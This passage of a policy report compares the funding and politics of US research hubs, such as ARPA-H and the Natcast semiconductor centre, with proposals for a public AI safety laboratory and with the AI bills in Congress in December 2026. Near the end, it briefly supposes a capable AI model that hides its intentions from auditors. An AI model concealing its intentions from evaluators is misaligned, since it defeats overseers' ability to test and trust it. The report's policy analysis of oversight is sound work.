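On 26 September 2023 ARPA-H announced hubs in Dallas and the Boston area. Roll Call's *ARPA-H announces first two regional hubs* (2023) describes the hubs as an alternative to putting everything in one city, after years of jockeying in Congress. A third hub was in the Washington area, a location the Senate's bill would have ruled out. The Texas Tribune's *Dallas selected as one of three national hubs* (2023) reports that local health institutions in all 50 states were to join as "spokes".

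A network with a member in every state takes distributive politics about as far as it can go. The network cannot explain the first $1 billion, which Congress had already provided, but it could have helped ARPA-H in later years. ARPA-H was still starting new work in September 2026, when it put $62 million into an AI system for heart care (Hughes, 2026, *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*).

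### The semiconductor centre that lost its operator

Having sites in several states did not protect the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Congress ordered the Commerce Department to set up this research consortium in a defence law for 2021, and provided $11 billion for semiconductor research in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The department wanted an independent non-profit to run the centre, and the result was Natcast, founded in 2023. Natcast planned three main facilities:

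- Albany, New York, for printing very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, with up to $825 million at first.
- California, for chip design.
- Arizona, for packaging, the stage at which manufacturers assemble finished chips.

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department and Natcast signed a ten-year agreement. *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast*, a notice from NIST, the department's standards institute, gives the award as up to $6.3 billion. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, put it at more than $7.4 billion, probably because he included the packaging facility.

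Lutnick declared the agreement void on 25 August 2025. In his letter to Natcast's chief executive, he relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, which requires an agency to get specific permission from Congress before it sets up a corporation to act on its behalf (Lutnick, 2025). He argued that Congress had ordered the department to create a centre but had not authorized a separate company to operate it.

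The law was less settled than the letter suggests. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Justice Department had informally told the Biden administration that the plan was legal, but later decided that its reasoning had been wrong. Natcast laid off most of its staff, and all three facilities lost their federal funding.

Natcast's founders had made it independent partly to keep it "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding", as one adviser told Zhang. The agreement obliged the department to pay every year and limited its right to withdraw. Lutnick objected to these terms, saying they would constrain future administrations. But some people who oversaw Natcast thought it had too little independence, because the department could veto any of its programmes.

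The three host states had six senators, but Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to end the agreement. The usual theory leaves out this risk. Members with a local interest in a laboratory can defend its budget, but they have much less control over a Secretary who refuses to spend the money as planned.

Congress's auditors found in August 2026 that the department had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion, or 71 per cent of the $11 billion. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) also says that the law still requires a centre and that the department's plan to re-establish it lacks detail. The department agreed to write a better plan. Meanwhile it has been funding companies, and in June it completed a $150 million award to xLight, which is building a new kind of light source for making chips, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). NIST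 had earlier called this its first award since taking over the centre, and said the government would receive $150 million of equity in return.

### How the hubs compare

| Project | First large sum | Where the work was to be | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | $400 million from the 2009 stimulus | Grants anywhere | Nothing for 2010, then regular funding from 2011 |
| Super Collider | Construction backed in 1987, at $4.4 billion by 1988 | One site in Texas | Congress cancelled it in 1993, after about $2 billion |
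| ARPA-H | $1 billion for 2022 | Three hubs and a network in 50 states | Funding new projects in 2026 |
| Semiconductor centre | Part of $11 billion provided in 2022 | Three main sites in three states | The Commerce Secretary voided its operator's agreement in 2025 |
| Energy Innovation Hubs | $66 million for 2010 | Mostly several sites per hub | Hubs on three subjects still running in 2026 |

The hubs differ from the Super Collider mainly in size. DOE expected to spend at most $135 million on one hub over five years, far below the $1 billion at which Riordan thinks a national contest becomes hard to avoid. Some laboratories, such as Argonne, wanted a hub, but there was no scramble in 2009 like those for the collider and ARPA-H.

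This may also be why leaving the location undecided won the hubs so little support, because a hub was too small for most members to fight for before they knew who would get it. Each of the 25 states bidding for the collider could hope for an average of $176 million (4,400 ÷ 25). All eight hubs together would have cost $1,080 million over five years, or about $22 million for each of the 50 states. These averages assume that every state was equally likely to win, which was never true, but the difference is large.

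When Congress gave ARPA-H $1 billion, the agency's structure was at least as vague as that of the hubs in 2009, and the House and Senate still disagreed about how closely to tie it to the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. Congress funded it despite the vagueness and possible overlap. A President had asked for the agency in a national address, it was to work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and many states hoped to host it. Members may be readier to overlook a poor plan when they have reasons like these to want the programme.

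On this reading, geography might have mattered in 2009 without anyone mentioning it, because few members had a local reason to overlook DOE's weak planning. But the House committee's complaints were accurate, and it treated other poorly explained requests similarly. ARPA-E's failure to get even $10 million is also evidence against geography as the main explanation.

The hubs have fared better than the semiconductor centre through changes of president. DOE gave the awards to existing laboratories and universities, many of which already worked for the department, so it did not have to create a new corporation. The 2018 act gave the hubs the explicit legal basis that Natcast lacked. Several hubs have lasted much longer than Natcast, although their annual funding looks less secure than its ten-year agreement.

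### Laboratories that avoided a fight

The federal government can set up a single-site laboratory very quickly if it does not have to persuade Congress about the location. The Army chose Los Alamos in November 1942, and scientists were working there by the following spring. The Army picked the place for secrecy and isolation, and paid from its war budget for a purpose that only a few people in Congress knew. States could not lobby for the laboratory because they did not know about it. A civilian energy laboratory in 2009 had neither secrecy nor a war budget.

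A closer peacetime example is the Joint BioEnergy Institute, the single-site centre that Lawrence Berkeley led. It was small and needed no new building. The other two Bioenergy Research Centers were led from Tennessee and Wisconsin, so DOE could let this one work in a single building and still have lead institutions in three states. Chu's plan for eight hubs could have worked the same way, with one building per hub and up to eight host states.

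A state or region can also fund the laboratory, so that taxpayers elsewhere do not pay for a project that benefits one place. Natcast's planners admired imec, a Belgian semiconductor laboratory that began in 1984 with money only from the government of Flanders, the region that stood to gain the jobs. By 2024, Zhang reports, industry provided 75 per cent of imec's budget.

New York has done something similar in Albany, where it committed $1 billion to expand a research complex that dates from 1997. The site lost its planned federal money in 2025, but the new centre opened in November 2026. *NY Creates unveils latest in chips manufacturing efforts* (Shrestha, 2026) reports that it is the first publicly owned centre in North America for the most precise form of extreme ultraviolet printing. *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026) reports that the centre's machine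 has processed its first silicon wafers but must still pass further checks before companies can use it.

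## What would a public AI safety centre face?

A public AI safety centre would probably face the same complaints about overlap and vague planning as the hubs did, but its hardest problems would be new. Private companies own the models it would need to study, and they pay researchers several times what the government can. Congress is also concentrating on testing and regulating those companies' models. That is the focus of the three main bills on advanced AI in December 2026, in which a public laboratory is at most a side issue.

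### Laboratories, evaluators and regulators

People use "AI safety centre" for three kinds of body. A research laboratory looks for ways to make AI safe, for example by working out what happens inside a model or how to keep control of one that misbehaves. An evaluator tests particular models, for instance to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator sets rules and can punish a company or stop it from releasing a model. The hubs were laboratories, so their history is most useful for judging proposals to create another laboratory.

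The US government already has a small AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, and has voluntary agreements with AI companies. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, less than half of what Chu wanted for one hub. The memo calls this funding precarious but says CAISI's rigorous tests won the trust of industry and government.

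CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, started with £100 million. The memo puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of the British institute's, though the £100 million was initial funding and may have covered more than one year. The British institute is the best evidence that a government can hire in this field. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, praises it for cutting through red tape quickly. The European Union's AI Office, however, struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff.

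Some companies have also let outside evaluators in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies can still redact some of what the evaluators publish. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

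### Three plans and their budgets

The least ambitious plan is to enlarge CAISI. In its 2025 memo, the Federation of American Scientists calls the larger version "CAISI+" and gives it three jobs: testing models, warning the President about emergencies, and research on making AI reliable and secure. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Setting it up would cost $155 to $275 million, and running it $67 to $155 million a year. Over five years, that comes to:

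- Low estimate: 155 + (5 × 67) = $490 million
- High estimate: 275 + (5 × 155) = $1,050 million

These sums assume full running costs from the first year, so they are probably a little high. Chu's eight hubs would have cost $1.08 billion over five years, or about $1.6 billion in today's money. CAISI+ would therefore cost 30 to 65 per cent as much as the plan Congress cut in 2009.

CAISI+ would stay inside NIST. Its most unusual feature would be a computing centre with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments. It would run less sensitive tests on computers at DOE's national laboratories. Congress would authorize CAISI+ for five years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would review it after three.

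A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, proposes a new federally funded research and development centre. The government pays for such a centre and an outside organisation runs it, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory, and CAISI would help oversee it.

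The memo describes a pilot with dozens of researchers and support staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full laboratory. It compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a similar centre for the Defense Department with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. The memo also cites a panel of experts who advised that sponsors should set "the what" and let the laboratory decide "the how", which is close to how Kelly managed Bell Labs. But the laboratory would work on more than safety, since its duties would include international standards and advice on export controls.

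The European plan is much larger. The Centre for Future Generations wants a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory, to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would cost €30 to €35 billion over the first three years. That estimate comes from the think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI* (International Center for Future Generations). About €25 billion would go to data centres. The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would sit on a board that decided strategy and left daily decisions to the institution's leaders.

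| | CAISI+ | National AI Laboratory | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a pilot; perhaps $130 million at full size | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Site | A secure computing centre, plus DOE laboratories | Not covered in the main recommendations | A central facility for sensitive work, plus partners across Europe |
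| Control | A director inside NIST | An outside operator, sponsored by the Commerce Department | A board of member countries |
| Main work | Testing, emergency advice and safety research | Measurement, standards, security and export controls | Research on trustworthy AI, and building models |

Other proposals take the Manhattan Project as their model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* argues that the government should build models far more powerful than companies can afford to, including some that might be dangerous, to learn years in advance what such models can do. Getting that far ahead of companies has become much harder as they have spent more. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

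The label also covers plans for a national race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A US congressional commission recommended such a programme in November 2024, and an article in Lawfare replied that the broader Apollo programme would be a better model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers which safeguards the government would need if it took over AGI development. Safety is a condition for building AI in these plans, so they are poor guides to what a safety laboratory would need.

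### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | How far it goes | Sponsors |
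|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
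| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |

All three bills are at an early stage. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking advice on its wording, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. The FRONTIER Act has lost some Republican support. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) listed three sponsors from each party in July. But Obernolte, the Republican who led the bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version.

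The sponsors will also almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills, because this Congress ends in early January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control Congress from January, which may help, since all but one of the three bills' named sponsors are Democrats. But Trump would still have to sign a bill, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

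A new AI regulator could have a law but too little money, whereas the hubs had money long before they had a law of their own. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discussed an earlier plan for testing models before release. It argued that such a rule binds only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

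A research laboratory's best chance in Congress may therefore be as part of a larger CAISI. An agency that has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release will need better tests than now exist, and the laboratory could develop them. A draft House bill from earlier in the year, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), would at least give CAISI a basis in law, with a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary.

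### Would the hubs' old problems return?

A new AI laboratory would face the House committee's complaint about redundancy early, because the rules for federally funded research centres require the sponsor to show that no existing body can meet the need. The Federation of American Scientists reviews the likely rivals in its plan for the National AI Laboratory. The Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence, a centre that NIST already sponsors works on cybersecurity, and laboratories such as Los Alamos mostly use AI to speed up other science.

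This is a better answer than DOE had ready in the spring of 2009, but it is weakest on how the laboratory would differ from CAISI. Both bodies would test models, develop standards and study security. Under the memo's plan, CAISI would coordinate policy and oversee the laboratory, which would do the large-scale technical work. An appropriator could reasonably ask why Congress should not simply enlarge CAISI. CAISI+ largely avoids this question because it builds on the body that already does the work.

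Cheaper programmes can also be accused of duplication. H.R. 6402, a House bill, would fund safe-AI research through grants and would not need a laboratory. congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* lists "possible bureaucratic duplication" among the bill's drawbacks. The hub debate suggests that a general claim to be different will not answer this complaint. A centre would need to name a job that nobody else has, such as testing the internal workings of several companies' models in one secure place.

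DOE was slow to explain the hubs' sites, staff and milestones. Of the two American plans, CAISI+ is better prepared on these points. It includes a range for the number of staff, a rough division of their work, and a timetable that begins with borrowed computers in the first six months and reaches full operation after eighteen months. It also gives technical reasons for the kind of site it needs, but does not specify a town or host laboratory. The plan for the National AI Laboratory has more detail on its legal form than on its site or milestones.

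A contest among states for the site would probably gain the centre few supporters, because at $67 to $155 million a year the centre would be closer in size to a few hubs than to the Super Collider. Leaving the site open could still make sense if many states hoped to win the centre, but appropriators would have more reason to notice that the plan named no site. As a compromise, a sponsor could publish the site requirements and a short list of buildings that meet them before the first hearing.

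Both American AI plans keep their core in the Commerce Department, which would make it harder for Congress to fund some parts and reject others, as it did with the hubs. The CAISI+ memo calls for multi-year funding in a separate budget line. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests that, as a first step, Congress set a minimum for CAISI within NIST's existing funding. A separate line offers only partial protection, because opponents can strike it out all at once, as appropriators did with DOE's first request for ARPA-E.

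CAISI+ would still depend on two spending bills. Congress funds NIST through the commerce, justice and science bill, and DOE's laboratories through the energy and water bill. If the centre relies on DOE's computers, a second set of appropriators could slow it down without voting on it. A written agreement between the two departments that sets a price for the computing would reduce this risk.

The pilot version of the National AI Laboratory is much like the House's 2009 offer to fund one hub first. A pilot costs less and gives appropriators something to inspect, but it would also delay the full laboratory, and in AI that delay matters. Recent research centres of this type took about 18 months to set up after the first public notice. If Congress then waited a year for results, it could not consider the full laboratory until two and a half years after the notice. To save time, Congress could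 agree in advance what would count as success and when it would decide.

Congress could instead fund several small centres at once. They could try rival approaches to safety, and if they had the same budget and task, Congress could learn from comparing them, which it never managed to do with the hubs. But each centre would need its own access to models and secure computers, which are the hardest things to duplicate. It made more sense to have eight hubs because they worked on separate problems with separate equipment.

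### The pull towards a network

Europe has already seen a change similar to the hubs' move from one building to a consortium. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, first promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. The result was the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which links existing institutions across the continent, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*. The Commission calls it a "virtual institute" and is funding the pilot with €107 million, according to *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). That is less than 0.4 per cent of the think tank's lowest estimate of what a CERN for AI would cost. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

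The two projects differ in purpose as well as budget. RAISE is mainly about using AI in science, such as cancer research and earthquake prediction, rather than about safety. Von der Leyen may also have liked the CERN name without wanting a central laboratory. Still, the episode shows that a famous name commits a government to very little. "CERN" and "Bell Lablets" both suggested a place, but in both cases the officials who wrote the detailed rules ended up with a partnership.

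The European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, deliberately uses distributive politics in its design. A central facility would handle sensitive work, while directors of other programmes would fund teams at partner institutions. One advantage, it writes, is that more countries could benefit "without compromising on a single, optimal location". This is more honest than describing one building and then accepting several. The think tank also recognises that member countries might favour projects that helped their own industries if they had much influence over individual programmes.

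An American research centre might face less of this pull than the hubs did, because it would not have to begin as a team of existing institutions. The sponsor of a federally funded research centre picks its operator. MITRE, a non-profit, won the contracts to run NIST's cybersecurity centre and one of the Department of Homeland Security's centres. A single operator can hire its own staff and put them in one place if the contract requires it.

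The operator would need a firm legal basis. The Commerce Secretary said Natcast lacked one when he cancelled its agreement to run the semiconductor centre. Federally funded research centres are established in the government's purchasing rules, so the National AI Laboratory would start from a stronger legal position than Natcast did. That position would be stronger still if Congress named the laboratory in a law, as it did for Homeland Security's first centre before the department set it up.

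### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that a hub could get most of what it needed to study. Chemists can buy or make battery materials, but an AI safety laboratory cannot buy a company's most advanced model. Some tests need the model's "weights", the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so companies have good reason to keep them on their own computers. A public laboratory without access would have to study weaker or openly available models and hope that the results applied to the most advanced ones.

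Access may therefore matter more than the laboratory's location. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading AI laboratories, so the evaluators would have to be spread among them. Chu's ideal of one building would apply only to the colleagues who develop their tests.

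How much computing adds to a centre's costs depends on its task. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a cluster for checking advanced models would need only 128 to 512 top-end chips. Meta used 16,000 to train one of its 2024 models, and xAI had a cluster of 200,000. A budget the size of a few hubs' could therefore cover a centre that tests models, but not one that trains its own leading models, which is why data centres take more than 70 per cent of the CERN for AI budget. Research that needs large experiments falls between the two, and a centre that starts with testing may come under pressure to grow.

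The gap in pay is also much wider. In its plan for the National AI Laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the cap on most federal pay, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. Some also own shares in AI companies, which makes government employment awkward. Howard Anderson feared that a hub would lose its best scientists, but an AI laboratory might not be able to hire the best researchers at all.

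A research centre run by an outside operator can pay more than the civil service, but it is unlikely to match the companies. The memo relies partly on other attractions, such as freedom to choose basic problems and to publish. It notes that many senior researchers had been looking for university posts despite much lower salaries. The budget for CAISI+ is about $0.8 million to $1 million a year for each technical employee ($67 million ÷ 80 and $155 million ÷ 150). That has to cover computing, security and support staff as well as pay. A hub with 70 researchers would have had about $0.5 million a year for each of them in today's money.

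Freedom to publish may conflict with secrecy. An AI centre would handle companies' trade secrets, and some of its tests might draw on classified information about nuclear weapons. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants to exempt CAISI's sensitive commercial information from freedom of information requests. A centre could publish its methods and keep particular results secret, but researchers who want an open scientific career might still hesitate to join.

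Secrecy is also a better argument for a single site than any Chu had. The nuclear modelling hub relied on remote working, which would be impossible with a computer cut off from outside networks, so anyone who needed the computer would have to use it on site. The secure part of the centre could be fairly small, with other staff elsewhere, but the people who study the most sensitive models would have to work in the same place, whether or not it made them more creative.

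Five years is a long time in AI. The CAISI+ memo called for full capacity by early 2027, less than two years after it was written, on the grounds that AI might transform the world within the current President's term. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of it takes effect only after 18 months. A centre could have stable funding for five years and still change its research plan every few months, but one tied to a single topic, as each hub was, might find in its second year that the problem had changed.

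### One site, a network or no new laboratory?

Supporters of a single centre think scattered grants do not create an institution. The Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* advocates "focused, integrated teams" and cites Bell Labs as an earlier example. It argues that research hubs funded by the National Science Foundation often become collections of professors' separate projects. In Europe, Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* makes a similar complaint about the Commission's programmes and calls for one pan-European research centre.

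The usual objection to a single site is that good researchers will not all move to one city, and the Super Collider did have trouble recruiting for Texas. The studies of proximity also suggest that sharing a building matters less to people who already work together. But those studies looked at ordinary research, where scientists can send each other their data. Secret model weights can't be shared as freely, so the case for one site is strong for work on them, even if proximity doesn't help researchers come up with new ideas. The case is weaker for the rest of safety research, much of which can be done on openly available models.

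A network can start sooner and employ people where they already work. The European Commission chose a network for RAISE, and H.R. 6402 would rely on grants. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar submission* accepted that RAISE, "if designed properly", could become the research hub in the Centre's own plan, so even supporters of a central institution see some use in a network. A network might also be less likely to commit the whole field to one mistaken approach, as the history of the Arpanet suggests.

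Critics answer that a network also divides responsibility. If a dangerous model appears, they argue, the President needs one person to call, and grant-holders cannot easily drop their other work to test it. The CAISI+ memo makes its director that person. A network of laboratories with a small central staff could perhaps do the same if its director had firmer control of money and staff than a hub's director did.

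Few people argue outright against a government safety laboratory, but most of those who might have campaigned for one have put other things first. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further. They described these as the minimum they expected and did not ask for a laboratory. Their choice makes sense if the main danger is that companies ignore methods that already exist, because a law could then help sooner than a new institution, and existing groups could provide the auditors.

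Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had also called for independent evaluators inside the companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

The argument against relying on audits alone is that an auditor with full access can still pass a very capable model that is hiding its intentions, if nobody knows how to test for that. Companies do a good deal of the research on such tests themselves, but they decide which results to publish and how long to wait before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with only about five companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private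 testers. These arguments support public expertise, which Congress could fund by enlarging CAISI. A separate laboratory is worth the extra 18 months only if CAISI cannot hire the people or do the long-term research, and the British institute's success in recruiting suggests that an ordinary government body can sometimes hire them.
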